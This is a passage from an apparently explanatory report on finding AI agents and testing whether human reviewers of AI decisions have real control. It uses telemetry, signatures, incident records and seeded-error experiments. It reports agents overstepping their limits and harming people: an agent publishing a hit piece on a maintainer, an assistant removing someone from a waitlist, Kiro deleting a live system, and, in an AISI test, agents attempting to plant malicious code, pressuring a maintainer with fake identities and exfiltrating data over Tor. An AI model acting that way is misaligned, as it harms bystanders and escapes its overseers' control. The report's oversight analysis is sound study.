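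For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant could find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice about the use of a tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one and judged that it fell outside the definition, and others may have ignored the duty. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is true, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". The law therefore yielded 18 audit reports and very little information about which of the other employers used automated tools.

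The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them, although the study could not test this.

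In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two about these tools in roughly two years. It had also reviewed the websites and documents of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

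Complaints were unlikely to work well here because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, and an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it sends no notice. The difference between one case and 17 suggests that a more thorough inspector can find many more cases in the same public material. The true number could be higher still, because that material leaves out tools that no employer has mentioned.

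The EU's draft guidelines would close part of this gap. Under them, a European provider of a ranking tool could not take the tool outside the law, as a New York employer can, by giving a person enough say in the decision, at least on paper. European providers judge for themselves whether they meet an Article 6(3) condition, but they must record that judgement and register the system. A provider that wrongly decides its system is not on the Annex III list in the first place leaves no such record, and would look much like one of the 373 employers.

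### Registering agents

Because many agents fall outside lists of high-risk uses, some people propose registering agents regardless of their use. In 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry that would require developers to register large AI models before operating them. *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) discusses a registration framework for agents and links it to a gap in accountability.

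Such a register would let a regulator that received a complaint about the claims agent look up who built it, who uses it, what it may do and who can stop it. If the software company discovered a fault, the regulator could find every other insurer using the same version. Registration would also give each agent a responsible organisation before anything went wrong, which is useful when a provider, a deployer and the supplier of the underlying language model could each blame one of the others.

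Opponents can point out that there is no good unit to register. The insurer might count the claims agent as one system, or as three if separate components read invoices, check policies and order payments. It may also run hundreds of copies at once. The entry could go out of date whenever the insurer changes the language model, adds a tool or raises the payment limit from €1,000 to €5,000. An office worker who connects a chatbot to a mailbox may have created an agent without realising it. A register that included everything would make the claims agent hard to find among thousands of harmless scheduling tools, and small companies would feel the cost most.

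The trading rules suggest partial answers. A firm gives each set of software or strategy one code, however many instruments it trades, and uses that code in every report. An insurer could do the same for an agent and file a new entry only when its tools, limits or purpose changed. A duty to register could also depend on what an agent can do, such as move money, refuse a service or change official records. These abilities are easier to verify than whether the agent "substantially assists" someone, because an inspector can read its permissions.

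A register built this way would probably be worth its cost for agents that handle money or decide what people are entitled to, but probably not for agents in general. Local Law 144 is a reason to doubt that registration would achieve much without inspections. Careless companies might not file, so the register could miss the agents that most need attention. A regulator would need another source of information to find them.

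## Finding systems through usage data, network identity and incidents

An unregistered agent still produces records outside the organisation that runs it. The company that supplies its language model processes its requests, and the websites and banks it deals with receive its traffic. If it does harm, someone may complain or publish an account of it. A regulator can use these records to find systems, although nobody designed the records to measure oversight.

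### What a model supplier can see

Companies that build agents usually rent the language model from a supplier and reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. When an agent needs a tool, the model produces a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file or send a message. The supplier's automatically collected usage records, called telemetry, can therefore show what an agent does and some of the instructions it works under.

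Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates oversight from two sets of these records. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which thousands of customers use for many kinds of work. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of these calls belonged to the same task. The second set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in this set, but it covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

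Anthropic had its model Claude read each API call in context and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single action.

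About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common in harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. One difficulty is that a conversation can include the words of someone who isn't directing the agent, as when an agent moderates a user's post. However, a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see. The safest reading is that roughly a quarter or more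 of the calls had no human involvement that Anthropic could detect.

Suppose that the supplier of the claims agent's model ran the same analysis. It might get these results:

| Action | What the supplier sees | Likely classification | Actual oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €1,000 | A payment order with no approval step | No human | Nobody reviews it |
| Send a query | A message, after a letter from the policyholder | Possibly a human, because of the letter | Nobody reviews it |
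| Pay more than €1,000 | A request for approval | Human involved | Nine minutes with the full file |
| Refuse | A request for approval | Human involved | 45 seconds with a summary |

The supplier would find the unsupervised small payments but would count the refusals as supervised. Approvals 45 seconds apart would be a clue, but the supplier would have to link separate calls to notice the pattern, and the approvals might never pass through the model. Telemetry is therefore much more useful for finding agents that act alone than for finding reviewers who only appear to review.

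The share of calls that are irreversible can also be much smaller than the share of tasks that include an irreversible step. If a typical task took 20 calls and included at most one irreversible step, 0.8% of calls would correspond to 16% of tasks. Long tasks contribute more calls to the sample than short ones, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

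The Claude Code data show how oversight changes as people get used to an agent. By default, users must approve each action. Those with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

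Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Of the interruptions that Claude classified, 17% occurred when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and had little to do with catching errors. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the users who switch off approval to avoid hundreds of prompts are also evidence for it.

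These figures describe late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it was studying whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

A supplier's records also cover only its own models. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, who had rejected the agent's code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer calls* reports that the agent's operator rotated between several AI models. If different companies supplied them, each company saw only part of what the agent did.

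### How many flags would be right

Anthropic's study estimates how common unsupervised actions are, but a regulator could not use it to find a particular insurer. To protect customers' privacy, the study leaves out any group of actions that too few of them perform. A supplier could instead score each customer's deployment and flag those that seem to lack human review. But if such deployments are rare, most of the flags will be wrong, even with a good detector.

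Suppose there are 100,000 deployments and 2% of them lack review. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of the deployments that lack review. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of those that have review.

| | Lacks review | Has review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged deployments, just over a quarter, lack review. A regulator that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse 4,900 deployers. The flags are still useful, because inspecting 6,700 deployments at random would find only about 134 that lack review.

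Someone has to follow up each flag, for example by asking how many decisions the system makes, how many people review them and how much time the reviewers have. Inspecting the agent's code could show where it asks for approval. At two hours per flag, the work would take 13,400 hours, about a year of full-time work for eight people.

The regulator could reduce false positives by looking first at deployments that are more likely to lack review. Suppose that 5,000 of the deployments can move money or refuse a service, and 20% of these lack review. The same detector would flag 1,100 of them, of which 900 would actually lack review. The regulator would not look at the other 1,000 unreviewed deployments, which it might accept if their mistakes do little harm.

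Claude was usually right when it found no human, but it might not be in such a search. Calls without a human made up a quarter or more of Anthropic's sample, and where they are much rarer, the same classifier would raise more false alarms for every real case. Its sensitivity might also be well below 90% if many of the unreviewed deployments resembled the benefits office, where every file records an approval.

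### What an identifier contains

A website or bank that deals with an agent might recognise it without help from the model supplier. Websites have traditionally identified automated visitors by their User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself, and by their IP address, a number that shows where traffic comes from. Anyone can copy a User-Agent. IP addresses are harder to fake, but an agent often runs on rented cloud computers, so its address may reveal more about the cloud company than about the agent's operator.

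*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature that websites can check. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key to sign requests, and publishes the other at a web address so that anyone can check the signatures.

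Suppose that the insurer's payment tool sends the claims agent's orders to a bank in this way. Each request would carry three extra pieces of information:

| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the insurer's public keys |
| Signature-Input | Which parts of the request the signature covers, when it was created and expires, and which key to use |
| Signature | The signature itself |

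The bank fetches the key from the address and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the bank knows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It can then recognise the same party the next day, limit the number of requests it accepts from them or block them. The insurer can replace its keys without losing its identity, because its identifier is the address.

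A valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the payment. The minimum signature covers the name of the receiving site and the agent's key address but not the payment amount, so anyone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same bank until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. They also let the signer cover a digest, a short code calculated from the request's contents, but do not require it, so a bank should insist on one for payments.

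The draft also has no standard field for human approval. The insurer could add and sign a header naming the person who approved a payment. This would give the bank something like the decision-maker field in a trading report. It would have the same weakness, because the signature would prove that the insurer's system named the approver, but not that the approver had looked at the claim.

A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), defines a file in which an operator tells websites its agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. A regulator could compare the stated purpose with what the agent does, but the operator writes the description itself.

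### Agents that do not identify themselves

Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major say that their protocol is meant for honest clients. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation can abandon the agent's address and set up another. A website may reject an unsigned request and ask for a signature, and a bank could require signing in its contracts with business customers. An online shop is less able to require signatures, because its human customers' browsers send unsigned requests too. An agent that operates an ordinary browser can therefore pass for a human customer.

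Few developers had made their agents easy to recognise by the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues closed their index of 30 widely used agents. Seven of the agents had published stable User-Agents and IP address ranges. Six combined Chrome-like User-Agents with residential or local IP addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented default of disclosing that they were AI, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Staufer concludes in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart.

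Some developers dispute that an agent acting for a person should follow the rules for bots. Perplexity argues that its assistants work like human ones when they fetch pages for a user, and uses this to justify ignoring robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison has some force for reading a public page, but less for purchases and payments, where the other party may need to know whether a person checked the order.

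The index also shows how little developers publish about safety. For each agent, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They used public documents and did not test the agents, so a developer may have safeguards that it has not described. The index lists products, and excludes specialised agents and those that a company uses only internally. An auditor could use it to question a supplier, but would not find the claims agent in it.

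Government work on identity has begun mostly with agents inside organisations. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and record its actions under its own identity. They also ask how to connect an agent's identity to a human's when the human has to approve something. Such a connection would help in a case like Manji's startup, where a coding agent submitted approvals through a person's account.

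The project would initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources, the ones a website most needs to identify. It was still at an early stage in late 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the paper, and a conference session on 10 November covered the feedback and next steps. Separately, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, which includes research on how agents prove their identity.

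The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026. It recommends giving each agent a distinct identity, naming who is responsible for its operation and logging what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Professional Security reports that the NCSC also advises organisations whose agents contact outside systems to make the source of that activity as easy as possible for others to identify. If the insurer followed this advice, a clinic that received a strange query could tell that an agent had sent it and know whom to call. But organisations can ignore this advice, and formal guidance is still to come.

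### Incidents

An incident can expose an agent that has no registration or identifier, and sometimes how little supervision it had. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent MJ Rathbun until its operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator claimed not to have commissioned the agent's article about Shambaugh or read it before it was published. Without the article, few people would have had reason to ask how the agent was supervised.

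The person harmed by an agent may have no connection with it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an ABC News report from August 2026 about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

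Organisations may disagree about what an incident reveals. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, write that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that at least some of this access had not required a second person before, whichever account of the cause is right.

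Incidents are a poor way to find errors that look like normal business. If the insurer refuses a valid claim, the policyholder may assume that a person considered it properly, and if it closes a claim after an unanswered query, the policyholder may blame the post. A regulator that waited for incidents would probably hear about a conspicuous failure long before it heard about the 15 claims a day that the insurer closes unpaid.

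In July 2026, an incident revealed a lack of supervision at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which specialises in testing AI. AISI had given agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left them internet access and switched off the model developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

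The actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They could have intervened at any time, but AISI had no system monitoring for such behaviour during the test. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as the models became more capable.

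A register would not have exposed this gap, since AISI knew which agents it was running and why. One agent's use of Tor triggered the alert, and a less conspicuous route might have gone unnoticed for longer. After the alert, staff searched the records of all 122 runs to find out what else had happened. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test and auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

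## Testing whether a human reviewer has real control

Once an auditor has identified a system and the person who is supposed to review its decisions, the auditor needs to establish whether that person can change them. How European data protection law applies to decisions about people already depends on this.

### When review counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies in every sector, so it can cover the claims agent even though the AI Act probably does not classify that agent as high-risk. Article 22 already applies, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act.

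The leading judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

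The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and all of them require safeguards.

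According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. A job description therefore cannot establish whether the people who formally decide have real control. Someone has to find out how often they depart from the system's output.

The judgment does not set out what a reviewer must do, so regulators have tried to. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, lists questions about the reviewer's information, competence, workload and authority. It sets no minimum time per decision, because that depends on the context, but it treats review as less meaningful when the reviewer has less time. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the finished guidance that July.

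The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more specific. UK law has its own version of the GDPR, which now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a reviewer should:

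- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes this guidance as a draft that is under consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice.

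The insurer's claims handler sees each refusal before it takes effect and can send it back, so the first three criteria are at least formally met. But the handler was trained only with a guide to the screen and sees a summary instead of the file, so the refusals would probably count as solely automated. That would be a serious problem for the insurer because the agent reads medical documents. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

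The 15 claims a day that close after an unanswered query are harder to classify. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human is not making its own decision. A British insurer could argue that the 30-day limit is such a rule. A policyholder could reply that the agent chose to send the query, and that the rule would not have applied otherwise.

### What the records show

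Records of review times and overrides are usually the easiest evidence to collect. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused using an automated system. At that average, a single five-minute review would use up the time for 250 claims, so few of the reviews can have been careful.

In Poland, job-centre staff could correct the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people, but they reportedly changed fewer than 1% of them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests one likely reason is that staff were discouraged from making corrections. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and one employee recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff had the authority to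 disagree with the algorithm, but doing so was riskier than agreeing. The officer at the benefits office, who has to write a justification only when rejecting a recommendation, faces a milder form of the same problem.

The same process can also give some people a real review and others only a nominal one. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of them believed the scores only supported a manager's decision, but the ICO saw evidence that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been told to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

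It is better to calculate review times and overrides separately for each kind of output, starting with the kind that harms people. An auditor who averaged the review times for all these candidates might conclude that the manager was fairly thorough. At the insurer, reviews average about 2.4 minutes when large payments and refusals are combined, but reviews of refusals average no more than 45 seconds.

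### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to calculate, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends it as a starting point for further investigation. It can only be a starting point, because a low rate can mean either that the reviewers are inattentive or that the system is good.

Suppose that reviewers change 50 of a system's 10,000 outputs. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they detect and correct, depends on how many outputs were wrong:

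| Wrong outputs | Outputs changed | Override rate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 200 | 50 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 5% |

The catch rate could be lower than the table shows, because some of the 50 outputs the reviewers changed may have been right. A high override rate can mislead for the same reason. People sometimes trust an algorithm too little (algorithm aversion), and a reviewer who rejects good outputs will look diligent in the statistics.

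The number of wrong outputs is hard to determine because the organisation's records do not distinguish errors that a reviewer missed from correct outputs that the reviewer approved. The auditor could ask experts to re-examine a random sample of the approved outputs. If 200 outputs were wrong and all 50 changes were justified, 150 errors remain among 9,950 approved outputs, and experts who re-examined 500 of them would find about eight. That result is compatible with anything from about 80 to 310 errors among all the approved outputs, which means the reviewers caught between 14% and 38% of errors. This estimate is imprecise for so much expert work, but it would be enough to show that the reviewers miss most errors.

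### Planting errors

The auditor can avoid this problem by planting errors, because the auditor then knows how many there are. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping and suggests repeating it regularly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls the planted errors canaries and suggests giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

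To test the insurer's claims handler, an auditor could collect old refusals that the insurer reversed on appeal, change the names and dates, and place two a day among the 80 that the handler reviews. After 50 working days, the handler would have seen 100 planted errors. The software would have to intercept any that the handler approved, so that no letter went out.

The result depends largely on which errors the auditor plants. If the errors are all absurd, such as a refusal for a policyholder who died before the treatment, the handler will seem better at catching errors than they are. Some realistic errors will be visible only in the medical documents, not in the summary the handler sees. The auditor should include these but report them separately, because a low catch rate for them is a reason to change the screen rather than the handler.

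Suppose the handler catches 80 of the 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 71% to 87%. If the auditor had seeded only 20 errors and the handler had caught 16, the interval would run from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre reviewer from an excellent one. To halve the width of the interval, the auditor needs roughly four times as many errors. If the handler caught 320 out of 400, for example, it would run from 76% to 84%.

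The interval accounts only for chance, not for seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones or for a handler who is more careful during the test. Monitoring can also do harm. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that it may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that it is workplace surveillance whose data an employer could use for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. A sensible compromise would be to tell staff that tests take place, but not when, and to keep the results out of decisions about pay.

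### A large test of reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded-error experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

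Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed six that they had refused.

Because there were so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. It is much less certain that the figure applies elsewhere, since the testers had none of their own work at stake. Anthropic again has a commercial interest in the result. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it entirely plausible that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier resists malicious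 instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Even if people reviewing their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan is probably easier to judge than an isolated command, and plans arrive less often. The rates suggest that people are willing to disagree with an agent when they have something substantial to review. They do not show that people catch more errors in plans, since users may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

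Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, so the comparison between them is incomplete. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but been unusable.

### Separating ability from willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise, deals with this by counting both hits and false alarms. A hit is a wrong output that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. The hit rate is the same as the catch rate. To measure false alarms, the auditor needs a set of outputs that experts have confirmed as correct.

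From these two rates the auditor can calculate the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A reviewer who tossed a coin to decide whether to reject each file would catch half of the seeded errors, but their false-alarm rate would also be 50%, so their d′ would be 0.

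The same rates give the reviewer's response bias, or general inclination to approve or reject:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c that they lean towards rejecting.

Suppose the auditor tests the claims handler twice, first with five minutes for each refusal and then with the usual 45 seconds:

| Time per refusal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
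|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 10% | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 45 seconds | 40% | 5% | −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39 | 0.95 |

Under time pressure the handler becomes both worse at recognising wrong refusals and more reluctant to reject anything. The handler also raises half as many false alarms, which a manager might mistake for an improvement. If only the reluctance had changed, d′ would have stayed at 2.12, and at the new false-alarm rate of 5% the handler would still have caught about 68% of the errors. The catch rate therefore fell by about 12 percentage points because of reluctance and 28 because of reduced ability, for a total of 40.

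This distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. A reluctant reviewer may need protection from blame, or a form that requires as much explanation for approving as for rejecting. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the system is right needs more time, better information or more training. In Poland, where staff feared having to explain themselves, extra training on the algorithm might have changed little.

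Automation bias can affect both measures. A reviewer may notice a problem but defer to the system, which raises c, or may stop looking for problems, which lowers d′. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time in some scenarios, even though they had the information they needed to catch the system's mistake.

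The insurer can also use these measures to estimate the consequences for patients. If eight of the 80 daily refusals are wrong, a handler with 45 seconds per refusal will catch about three of the wrong ones and let five through, and will also send back three or four correct refusals. With five minutes per refusal, the handler would let through fewer than two wrong ones but send back about seven correct ones, and the work would take six hours and 40 minutes instead of one hour. The insurer would pay for most of an extra working day to prevent about three wrongful refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which treatments are being refused.

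The formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width. Real reviewers may not fit this exactly, so d′ is more reliable for comparing one reviewer under different conditions than as an absolute grade.

### Checklists or experiments

Testing reviewers in experiments is expensive, and most auditors prefer checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might check whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, trained adequately and given a stop button. An auditor running an experiment would measure whether reviewers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the system correctly.

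A checklist is quick, but an organisation can satisfy it without its reviewers catching anything. It is also hard to decide what to include, because there is no clear limit to the items one could add about skills, working hours and job design. An experiment provides direct evidence, but it needs people who know how to design studies and interpret the results. Its findings in one field, such as hiring, may not apply to another, such as medicine. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. When the experiment tests fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to score the reviewer against.

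Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. They suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

A checklist is much better at showing that review has failed than at showing that it works. An auditor could reject the claims handler's 45-second reviews in an afternoon without planting any errors. The senior handler, who has the time, the file and the training to judge a payment, would pass almost any checklist. The insurer relies on the senior handler's review, so the auditor would learn something new from a seeded test there. But the senior handler sees only 20 large payments a day, and planting one error daily would take 100 working days to reach 100 errors. The auditor might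 have to accept a wider confidence interval, or run a separate session with old files, in which the handler would know that it was a test.

### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

Both kinds of test measure a reviewer at one moment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work itself makes reviewers worse over time, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over a task, the people supervising it practise less and lose both their skill and their sense of what is going on. They are then poorly prepared to step in when the machine fails, which is when they are most needed.

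Agents may make this worse, since their records are too long to read and their constant requests for approval encourage people to approve by habit. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Review would then become even weaker without anyone intending it.

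The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a longer plan is still running. The paper also argues that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and cannot cure fatigue.

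The evidence for loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on studies of related activities, such as writing essays with a language model. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so habit or tiredness explains it better than fading expertise does, and a night's sleep might reverse it.

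However, Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, described in the previous section, found that experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where their attention is useful, as skilled supervisors do. But Anthropic did not measure how many errors these users missed, so they could have interrupted more often and still caught a smaller share. Interrupting also doesn't help when a decision does harm as soon as it takes effect. The insurer's handlers cannot interrupt the agent anyway, because neither of them controls the switch.

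Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be useful even if skills do not fade. Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence theirs. Employers can limit session length, rotate staff between tasks and stop rewarding people for the number of files they clear. Reviewers can also regularly do the underlying work without the agent. At the insurer, the claims handler could settle ten claims a week from the original documents. This would keep the handler in practice, and the claims on which the handler and the agent disagreed would give the auditor new possible errors to examine.

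These measures take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people also like systems less when the design makes them think harder. A supplier that competes on convenience therefore has little reason to add such measures.

A large deployer could test the argument directly by giving new and long-serving reviewers the same seeded errors, then retesting the same people a year later. If d′ fell as reviewers gained experience with the agent, they would be losing the ability to recognise its mistakes, and the obvious remedy would be practice without the agent. If d′ held steady while c rose, they could still recognise the mistakes but would have got used to approving them.

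## Writing down what the system is for

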